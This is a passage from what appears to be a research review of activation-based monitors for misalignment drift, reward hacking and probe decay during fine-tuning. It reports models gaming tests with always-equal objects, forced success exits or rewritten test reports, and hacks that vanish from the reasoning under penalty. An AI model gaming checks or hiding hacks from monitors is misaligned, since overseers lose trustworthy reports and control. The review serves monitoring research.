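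The test used three new datasets and three random seeds, for a total of 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. On the behavioural test, 217 checkpoints scored above the 6% line. The alarm missed four of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%). Even at that rate, false alarms add up over a long run.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
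|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. The autoencoder in this comparison was tiny, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's autoencoder would work.

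The seven directions overlap too much to count as separate measurements of character. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in the final drift of the calibration runs, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling along it as power-seeking rose. A monitor that used the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. Together, the readings can detect dangerous checkpoints, but a rise in the power-seeking reading is weak evidence that the model has become power-seeking in particular.

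The low error rates also depend on calibration data that includes cases where the same model became misaligned, though these can come from a different field than the one being tested. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the fitting and tested on it, the alarm missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. The remaining datasets had rarely or never made these models misaligned. When they added a dataset about reckless sports, which did make the models misaligned, the alarm caught most cases of harmful advice.

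### Harmless fine-tuning also moves the readings

Nghiem and colleagues also used the reckless-sports dataset as a control, training each model once on stories that endorse dangerous behaviour and once on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The safe stories moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, and Qwen 65% as far. Yet models trained on the safe stories gave misaligned replies less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for those trained on the dangerous ones.

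An alarm based on distance alone would have had trouble separating the two conditions. The pattern across the seven traits separated them much better, averaging 0.9% false alarms and 6.2% misses. The alarm did much worse on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints, all of them close to the 6% line.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. All 24 shifted partly in the same direction, and this shared movement made up about half the length of each shift. Without it, the shifts for traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

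Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the published code of Nghiem and colleagues to Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on medical advice. Training on entirely correct advice caused a shift in the power-seeking reading about twice as large as the additional shift caused by harmful content, yet it did not make the model behave worse on questions about its own interests. On some traits, readings from two fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed could differ by about a fifth of the full effect. A drift reading is therefore hard to interpret without a harmless fine-tune of the same size for comparison, and preferably two.

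### How early is the warning?

Within a training run, the seven-trait alarm gave hardly any warning before the model crossed the 6% line. The model crossed that line in 24 of the 36 test runs. The alarm went off before the crossing in four of those runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Kaplan draws the same conclusion from these results, noting that internal drift becomes significant at about the point where misbehaviour becomes measurable.

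This is roughly what we should expect, since the alarm was fitted to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. The measurement is also coarse. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so shorter leads would not show up, and the behavioural test used only 72 replies. Five misaligned replies are enough to cross the line, and a model with a true rate of 4% would produce at least that many about one time in six, so a lead or lag of one checkpoint could easily be due to chance.

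Kaplan's experiments, like OpenAI's, varied the proportion of harmful training data, here from none to all of 6,000 medical answers. In the behavioural test, each model answered 30 questions about its own interests, each in six wordings. The test measured the share of answers in which the model declined resources or powers that its task did not require. The table shows how far this share fell compared with the model trained only on correct advice.

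| Harmful share of the training data | Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

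With reasoning switched off, the internal reading and the behaviour changed together. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from noise at 25% harmful data, but both were at 50%. With reasoning on, the behaviour did not change detectably until 90%, so the internal reading would have looked like a very early warning, though an evaluator could have got much the same warning by turning reasoning off. In a separate test at 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from 21 points to 5.

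OpenAI's result is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o does not reason before it answers. The toxic persona feature may be a better signal than a general trait direction. OpenAI's feature had risen at 5% harmful data, while Kaplan's power-seeking reading had not moved at 7.5%. The behavioural tests also differed. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious replies and ones promoting illegal or unethical acts, and a stricter test makes any internal signal seem earlier.

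The largest claimed lead of internal inspection over output testing comes from *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026). The method compares a fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, and removes features associated with style. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the size of the remaining difference revealed harmful medical advice when it made up 1% of the training data, whereas output testing detected nothing below 7.5%. The output test counted as negative if at most 5% of replies to 30 prompts were harmful, which allows one harmful reply. A model that gave harmful replies 3% of the time would pass that test more than three times out of four. The prompts came from the same field as the training data, so the method detected bad medical training and not a wider change of character.

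### What repeated behavioural tests would cost and miss

An internal alarm that goes off at the same time as a good behavioural test is useful only if it costs less or catches problems the test misses. With either method, a team that keeps its checkpoints can return to the last good one. Schreiber and Goldstein identified such checkpoints using behavioural tests alone. They evaluated eight checkpoints in each 40-step run, collecting 720 completions per model from 240 prompts. In one run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8, before misalignment appeared. Across all the misaligned runs, the last safe checkpoint had on average 93% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein identified these checkpoints only after the runs, by comparing the models with ones trained on secure code.

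The internal reading takes much less compute per checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor processes 115 prompts and generates no text, while their behavioural test needs 72 replies of up to 600 tokens and two grading calls for each. But calibrating the monitor took 12 fine-tuning runs per model, with a behavioural test at each of 156 checkpoints. A team would have to monitor more than a dozen similar runs before it avoided more behavioural tests than the calibration required. The monitor could suit a company that fine-tunes the same model every week, but it makes little sense for a single large run.

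A behavioural test needs many questions to detect a small change reliably. Kaplan calculates that a team needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned replies from 0.4% to 0.9%. Replies to different wordings of one question do not count as independent. The smallest fall in alignment that Kaplan's own test could detect was about 3 percentage points when the model started near 95% aligned, and 6 to 11 points when it started lower. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

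*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. A team might use this to focus on the questions most likely to reveal a problem.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Two grading models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Internal readings on ordinary prompts might avoid this problem, but none of these studies tested a model that was deliberately hiding a change.

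### Small models, LoRA and traits chosen in advance

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, mainly excepting GPT-4o. The seven-trait alarm, calibrated on the smaller models, was unreliable at 14 billion parameters. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but none in Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating it on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed to 16.4%. Nobody has tested it on the models above 200 billion parameters that fine-tuning on insecure code affects most consistently.

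Drift is easier to detect under LoRA because the model changes gradually. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the drift was complete within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the alarm missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. The alarm also failed completely on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, because it measures movement from the starting point. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, in runs of a few hundred steps at most.

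A fixed list of traits can miss a change in a trait that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's approach avoids the list, but Wang and colleagues still used prompts chosen to reveal misalignment. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. A reviewer could read 100 labels after each fine-tune. But Wang and colleagues already knew how the models misbehaved, so their study does not show whether a reviewer without that knowledge would have picked out these four features.

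## Detecting reward hacking from activations during reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment starts with bad examples in the training data, but in reinforcement learning a model can learn bad behaviour without them, because training strengthens whatever the scorer accepts. Suppose a task asks for a Python function that sorts a list, and the scorer checks whether the function's output for [3, 1, 2] equals [1, 2, 3]. Python lets a programmer define an object that counts as equal to everything. A function that returns such an object passes this and every other equality test without sorting anything, which is an example of reward hacking. Other hacks in the same setting end the test program early with a success code, or rewrite the test report so that failures appear as passes.

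Training can strengthen a hack only if the model sometimes tries it. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a toy experiment in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer. At first the model never gave that answer, so the loophole had no effect. The experimenter then made the sums harder, printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, and added an example that copied it. The share of hacked attempts rose from 0 to 100% in about five training steps.

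Fixed prompts can miss the start of reward hacking, because the first hacks may appear in only one attempt in a thousand. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the whole change in the toy run could happen between two readings. A monitor that scores every training transcript can find individual hacks and show the team which task needs fixing.

Comparing checkpoints is still useful because a model may still tend to hack even when its transcripts are clean. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with faulty tests until about 40% of its attempts were hacks, then switched to complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when shown a fixed set of hacked solutions, the model could still recognise the solution as wrong, predict that the faulty tests would accept it and explain why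 in about 73% of cases, a share that had hardly changed. When the faulty tests returned, hacking reached 25% of attempts after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

### Silent hacks and the Gemini 4 Argon run

The main alternative to reading activations is to have another language model read the written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that this can work far better than reading only a model's actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. The monitor ran in real time while a frontier agent trained, and it revealed hacks and bugs that the team could fix.

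This approach depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution characteristics associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning the reasoning did not mention them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

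If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones grew from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught only the openly discussed hacks would have counted 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the team would have seen a slight decrease in hacking while the total rose.

Google's run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A team that keeps penalties away from the reasoning therefore has less cause to distrust it, although the reasoning omitted some hacks from the beginning. Beigi and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning when they trained on the faulty tests. When they questioned their model directly about submitted solutions, it could explain some exploit mechanisms, but about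 a third of these were missing from its reasoning. Their activation readings were high in such cases too, which suggests internal inspection can find some of what the text omits.

### From labelled transcripts to an alarm

Building a detector starts with transcripts labelled as hacked or honest. The best labels come from tasks where a program can tell the two apart. Beigi and colleagues ran each solution through the faulty tests and a complete set, and counted it as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty tests and below 0.1 on the complete set. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in an existing benchmark, because human reviewers and model judges can both be unreliable. The honest examples should include some in which the model considers a hack and rejects it, because otherwise the detector may learn to flag any mention of cheating.

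The next choice is the layer, and published detectors differ widely. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) averages over the last four layers. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses layer 11 of GPT-OSS-20B. For their interventions, Beigi and colleagues picked the layer that best separated high and low scores on held-out examples, provided that neighbouring layers gave similar results. This is a sensible default for a detector too, since a good result at one layer may be due to chance if neighbouring layers don't show it.

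A linear probe then gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a pooling rule combines the thousands of scores from a long transcript into one number. The choice of rule matters because a hack may occupy only a small part of the text. For example, a hacked transcript of 10,000 tokens might have scores of 0.95 on the 50 tokens that carry out the hack and 0.05 on the rest. An honest transcript of the same length might have scores of 0.95 on 3 tokens, because the model mentions cheating in passing, and 0.08 on the rest.

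| Pooling rule | Hacked transcript | Honest transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| Score of the last token | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Number of tokens above 0.7 | 50 | 3 |

The average score and the last token's score rank the two transcripts in the wrong order, and the highest score cannot separate them. Counting the high-scoring tokens ranks them correctly, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu use a rule of this kind. Another option is to learn how much weight to give each token, which *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) does by building an attention head into the probe.

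Reading only one part of the transcript risks missing the signal, because its timing varies between models. When Wilhelm and colleagues had models reason before answering, scores peaked early in the reasoning in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen.

The last step is to choose a threshold using transcripts that were not used to fit the probe. Wong and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of honest validation examples. Their longer runs produced 256 attempts per step for 400 steps. If every attempt had been honest, that threshold would have produced about 13 false alarms per step and more than 5,000 over the run.

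### Two detectors tested on finished models

Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon 3), one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They passed the activations through sparse autoencoders and trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier flagged reward hacking when the average score over tokens and layers reached 0.5. They then tested it on other versions of the same models, which they had not used to build the classifier and whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples.

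The study compared the monitor's alarms with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers using the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixed versions and lowest for Llama with 5% hacking data. An F1 of 0.76 could mean that the monitor caught 76% of hacks and was right in 76% of its alarms, or that it caught every hack but was right in only 61% of its alarms. The study doesn't report a separate false alarm rate. On the models trained only on ordinary instructions, F1 was 1.00, so the monitor and GPT-4o agreed on every answer.

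These results don't show that activations are better than text for detecting reward hacking. GPT-4o's labels were treated as correct, so every disagreement counted as the monitor's error, even where the monitor may have detected something GPT-4o missed. The classifier's training labels were also crude. They depended on which version of the model wrote the text, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect fine-tuning instead of hacking. The monitor did transfer to new proportions of hacking data, but all the hacking examples came from one dataset.

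Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers much larger models and more realistic tasks. Goodfire sells tools of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It tested the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for AI agents and counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples of reward hacking include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution, so its definition is broader than passing a test with a fake answer.

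To find an internal signal of reward hacking, Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples, the same method that produces a trait direction. It then looked for the passages of internet text that activate this direction most strongly. One describes processors designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. This supports the reward hacking label, since the passage is about gaming a measure even though it doesn't involve cheating on code tests.

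Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model reading the written reasoning misses. That is a good reason to use both monitors, but it does not show which catches more hacks, because the text monitor may also catch some that the probes miss. A high hacking rate can also make a poor monitor look accurate. When 96% of attempts are hacks, a monitor that flags everything is right 96% of the time, so the important measure is how often it flags honest attempts.

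Goodfire also writes that reward hacking may be getting worse as models become more capable. But a more recent report, covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If hacks become rarer, a low false alarm rate will matter more.

### A monitor prepared before the hacking begins

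A detector cannot be trained on a model's own hacks until the model has started hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoid this delay by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write the examples. It produced 1,035 usable transcripts of programming problems: 534 that used a hack, 247 that considered one and rejected it, and 254 that solved the problem without mentioning hacks. They fed these transcripts to GPT-OSS-20B before its reinforcement learning and recorded its activations.

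The monitor is a small transformer that condenses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers. It was trained jointly to predict the next set of 128 numbers from the current set and to make the first number indicate hacking. A sigmoid turns that first number into the token's score. The monitor flags a transcript if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7.

They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had gone through 360 steps of reinforcement learning with faulty tests. This training had raised the model's hacking rate from 5 in 1,995 attempts to nearly half. In a test set of 553 transcripts, the monitor flagged every hacked transcript and 14 honest ones, about 5% of the honest total. Its AUROC on individual tokens was 0.995. A linear probe and a simple difference of averages, both built from the same texts, did worse.

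Some of the 14 false alarms would interest a developer. The labels depended only on the final answer, but another model found exploit-related reasoning in ten of the 14 transcripts. In one, GPT-OSS chose a hack but stopped before writing an answer. In others, it considered a hack but abandoned it.

Preparing the monitor early did not appear to make it less accurate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built three more versions using the later model's transcripts, its activations or both. All three also caught every hacked transcript, with similar numbers of false alarms. In this experiment, a team could have had a working monitor before reinforcement learning began.

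The experiment was an easy test, however. The synthetic transcripts contained the same three hacks that the tests allowed, and the prompt described each one and told the model not to use it. As a result, the model often named the hack openly in its reasoning, and the experiment provides little evidence about silent or unexpected hacks. The people who designed Claude's instructions had already read some of the later model's responses. The result comes from one fairly small update and one random seed, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the alarm rule as exploratory.

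Ustaomeroglu and Qu labelled transcripts as hacked using a program that looked for three code patterns in the final answer, so a simple text search would also have found every hacked transcript. In the toy arithmetic experiment, the probe separated hacked from honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time. Before the model began to write, the probe scored 0.565, close to chance. The experimenter changed the grader to require written steps, hoping to produce a disguised hack, but the model learned to do the arithmetic honestly. A team should therefore use a text search for any hack it can describe in advance, and judge an activation monitor by how well it detects hacks that the search cannot find.

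### Did any monitor catch the habit before it spread?

To test whether a model's activations can give early warning of reward hacking, a study has to follow the model through training with a detector built before the hacking began. Most published studies fail to meet at least one of these two requirements.

| Study | Where the detector came from | What it was applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | fine-tuned hacking and ordinary models | finished models |
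| Goodfire | synthetic code examples | finished models |
| *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* | the trained model's own attempts | the trained model |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | synthetic transcripts, before reinforcement learning | mainly the model after 360 steps |
| Beigi and colleagues | the model at step 200 | checkpoints throughout the run |
| Wong and colleagues | other datasets, before reinforcement learning | attempts throughout the run |

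Beigi and colleagues give the most detailed timeline. They looked for three abilities in the model: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether it will pass the faulty tests, and explaining how to exploit the difference. For each, they computed a direction from activations on a fixed set of problems and solutions, and questioned the model directly.

| Ability | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers to direct questions |
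|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the tests' verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164, so the exploit direction gave 68 steps of warning. Removing all three directions from the activations cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, so the directions seem to contribute to the behaviour.

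This is weaker evidence of early warning than it seems. The directions came from step 200, after hacking had set in, so nobody could have used them at step 96 of the same run. Direct questions gave nearly as much advance warning, and they also distinguished between checkpoints that looked equally safe. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those where the model most often showed all three abilities had a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those where it did so least often. The first ability is also useful for honest programming, so its appearance at step 22 is hardly a warning sign.

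The lead also depends on measuring it from the point where a quarter of attempts were hacks. In the example Beigi and colleagues trace through the run, the model was already using the always-equal trick at step 40, well before the exploit direction appeared. Running the complete tests on a sample of solutions might have revealed the problem before the activations did.

Wong and colleagues used a probe from the first step of training, but they penalised the attempts it flagged, so their results combine the probe's ability to detect hacks with the effect of training against it. Most of those runs still ended in hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor's score to adjust the reward in separate runs, where hacking stayed near zero. None of these studies both ran a ready-made activation monitor without letting it affect training and reported when it first correctly flagged hacking.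 The published evidence therefore does not show such a monitor catching reward hacking before it spread, though Anthropic has monitored activations on the training transcripts of its own models.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would save a sample of transcripts from every step and run a monitor prepared in advance over them. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 13 of 256 honest attempts, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If it caught nearly every hack, the number of alarms in a single step would be three standard deviations above that baseline once about 4% of attempts were hacks. Pooling ten steps would lower that threshold to a little over 1%. This assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same as the model changes and that hacking spreads slowly, as it did in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the toy arithmetic run, hacking would have taken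 over before the ten steps were complete.

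## Keeping probes and features valid as the model changes

A probe fitted before a training run can keep detecting reward hacking only if later checkpoints represent it along roughly the same direction. Training doesn't ensure this, because the loss depends on the model's output, and the optimiser can move information to other directions as long as later layers adapt. Probe drift, a change in a probe's readings across checkpoints, can therefore occur because the trait has changed or because the representation has moved and the probe no longer fits, and the readings alone aren't enough to determine which.

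### A direction that rotates by 60 degrees

Suppose activations have two entries. At the first checkpoint, the model represents deception along (1, 0), and a probe for deception reads the first entry. Further training rotates the deception direction clockwise by 60 degrees, to (0.5, −0.87). A deceptive reply that had the activation (2, 0) now has (1, −1.73). The reply is as deceptive as before, but the old probe's reading falls from 2 to 1.

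| Reply | Activation | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, before the rotation | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Honest and formal, before the rotation | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive, after the rotation | (1, −1.73) | 1 | 2 |
| Honest and formal, after the rotation | (1.73, 1) | 1.73 | 0 |
| Half as deceptive, no rotation | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The rotation changes the old probe's score in the same way as a real halving of deception would. With an alarm threshold of 1.5, the old probe would also miss the deceptive reply and flag the honest one, because formal style now has a component along the probe's direction. A probe refitted on labelled examples from the new checkpoint classifies both replies correctly.

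Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the old probe's AUROC for telling deceptive replies from neutral ones falls from 0.92 to 0.76. With a threshold of 1, it catches 50% of the deceptive replies instead of 84%. Its false alarm rate stays at 16%, so a team that watched only that rate would miss the decline.

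### How far directions move

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in the original Qwen3-0.6B and in a publicly released version trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Averaged over the 28 layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.45, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees. The direction hardly changed in the early layers, but the angle reached 80 degrees around layer 15. Probes refitted to the trained model still separated the two groups perfectly, so the model had kept the information.

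However, the test was easy. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary. The cosine may also exaggerate the problem. Even within the original model, two standard ways of estimating the direction produced results with an average cosine of only 0.85, though each separated the groups almost perfectly. When many directions can separate the groups, a low cosine does not prove that the old direction has stopped working.

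*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of how concept directions rotate from layer to layer, measures a baseline by splitting the labelled examples in half, estimating the direction separately from each half, and comparing the two estimates. A team can do the same at a single checkpoint. If the two estimates have a cosine similarity of only 0.8, a similarity of 0.8 between checkpoints is not evidence that the direction has rotated.

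Reinforcement learning doesn't always move directions this far. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), the directions for individual concepts moved by a cosine distance of only 0.018 to 0.033 at one late layer over 200 training steps. A rotation of that size, 11 to 15 degrees, would lower a probe's reading by about 3% at most. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor for reward hacking also kept working after 360 steps, though both runs were fairly short.

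In a technical report posted on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harmful request at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random starting weights to the finished chat model. The directions stayed similar within each of three periods (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) and changed much more between periods. The largest single shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning.

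All seven directions followed nearly the same course, and the average activation on harmless prompts jumped at the same checkpoints. This suggests that training reorganised the whole representation, not just the model's handling of harm. A team with limited time should therefore check its probes between training stages, especially after the first supervised fine-tuning.

### How often a frozen probe fails

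Whether the old probe still works matters more than the angle. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of this. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the models. The test covered 2,520 cases, spanning 12 kinds of update, six layers, and five training samples for each probe.

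| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) | 1.9% of cases | none |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation mostly left the probes intact, while fine-tuning damaged nearly half of them. The 2,520 cases are far from independent, because they come from only two models and four datasets, and the merged and unmerged versions of LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes. Even so, the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance.

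Probes for personal information degraded most often, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for the safe-or-unsafe distinction. The safe-or-unsafe probe held up well even when the fine-tuning targeted refusal and safety, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it.

AUROC can understate the damage to an alarm that must rarely go off by mistake. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes that read the model's replies lost 0.08 of AUROC, while those that read the prompt lost 0.03. This matters for monitoring training transcripts, which consist mostly of the model's own text.

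Training all the weights of a small model can make a probe nearly useless. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small transformers that were learning to predict short synthetic stories. After at most 1,500 further steps, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in all three runs. Using only a rotation to correct the new activations recovered about half of the lost accuracy, because the representation had also stretched and sheared. The two-dimensional example leaves out these changes.

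### Refitting the probe and keeping a reference set

The simplest remedy is to refit the probe at every checkpoint. Duan did this in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Refitting requires a labelled reference set, a fixed collection of texts such as hacked and honest solutions, which the team runs through each checkpoint. The team must leave some texts out of the fitting and use them to test the refitted probe.

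Labels that describe the text, such as whether a solution passes the complete tests, stay valid for every checkpoint. As the model learns, the team has to redo any labels that describe the model itself, because these may no longer be valid. For example, a false statement can be a mistake from an early checkpoint that hasn't learned the answer and a lie from a later one that has.

Refitting also makes readings harder to compare over time. Each new probe has its own scale, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things on two probes until the team has set both thresholds on the same harmless examples. Because each refit uses the same texts, a successful one shows that the model can distinguish hacked solutions from honest ones, not that it has become more likely to hack.

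It helps to keep the old probe and run it alongside the refitted one on the held-out part of the reference set.

| Old probe | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | The old probe still fits, so a changed reading on other texts comes from the model or from the texts |
| inaccurate | accurate | The representation has moved |
| inaccurate | inaccurate | The layer has lost the information, or a linear probe can no longer read it |

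Another of Dingeto's experiments illustrates the last row. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept certain words from the recent text readable in its activations, then dropped the objective and continued training. The AUROC of probes for these words fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000. Probes on a model trained without the extra objective scored 0.77. Since Dingeto refitted the probes at each checkpoint, the fall reflects a real loss of readable information.

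This comparison depends on a reference set that tests for the intended concept. Maruyama and Pace took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and refitted the direction at every checkpoint. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was very high even for the model with random weights, which had learned nothing about harm, so the direction must have been picking up particular words or other differences between the datasets.

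When another model reworded the test prompts, the AUROC of some early checkpoints fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even with random weights, so some superficial cue had survived the rewording. The clearest results came from harmless prompts that kept the structure of a harmful request but replaced its harmful content. On these, the untrained model scored close to chance and later checkpoints improved fairly steadily. The fine-tuned checkpoints did well on the reworded prompts too.

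A good reference set contains pairs of examples that differ only in the property of interest. One check that takes little compute is to fit the same probe to the model's activations before training, when its weights are still random. If that probe also does well, the labels can be predicted from surface features of the text, so a high score at a later checkpoint is weak evidence that the model has learned to represent the property.

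### Realigning activations without labels

A team that has no labels for a new checkpoint can translate its activations back into the old representation. It runs the same unlabelled texts through both checkpoints and fits a matrix A and an offset c so that Ax′ + c comes as close as possible to x, where x′ is the new activation and x the old one. The old probe then reads the translated activation:

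reading = w·(Ax′ + c) + b

In Dingeto's small transformers, a map of this kind, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes in every case. Duan tested a similar method on 216 cases. In 111 of them the probe had degraded enough to need repair, and the method repaired all 111. The criterion was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of what it had lost or if its AUROC rose above 0.70, but many probes recovered almost fully. For the personal information probes, AUROC was 0.855 before the update, fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair.

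Realignment can erase the change that the monitor is supposed to detect. A least-squares fit with an offset makes the average translated activation equal to the old average on the texts used for fitting. If fine-tuning has made the model more power-seeking on all of those texts, the offset cancels the shift, and a trait direction will show no drift. Realignment suits probes that compare one input with another, such as harmful and harmless requests, but it is risky for tracking a model's average character. Before relying on it for that purpose, a team should check that the realigned reading still separates a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one of the same size.

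Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update, such as the layer and how well the probe separated its training examples. For kinds of update absent from its training data, the predictor's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

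*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on an internal signal can make that signal less reliable. Repeated fixes prompted by the same alarm may indirectly have a similar effect.

### Dictionaries from different checkpoints

Sparse autoencoder features are harder to track across checkpoints than probes. A probe's labels define what it detects, so its target stays the same when it is refitted. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so after retraining it on a new checkpoint, someone has to match the new features to the old ones, and many have no counterpart.

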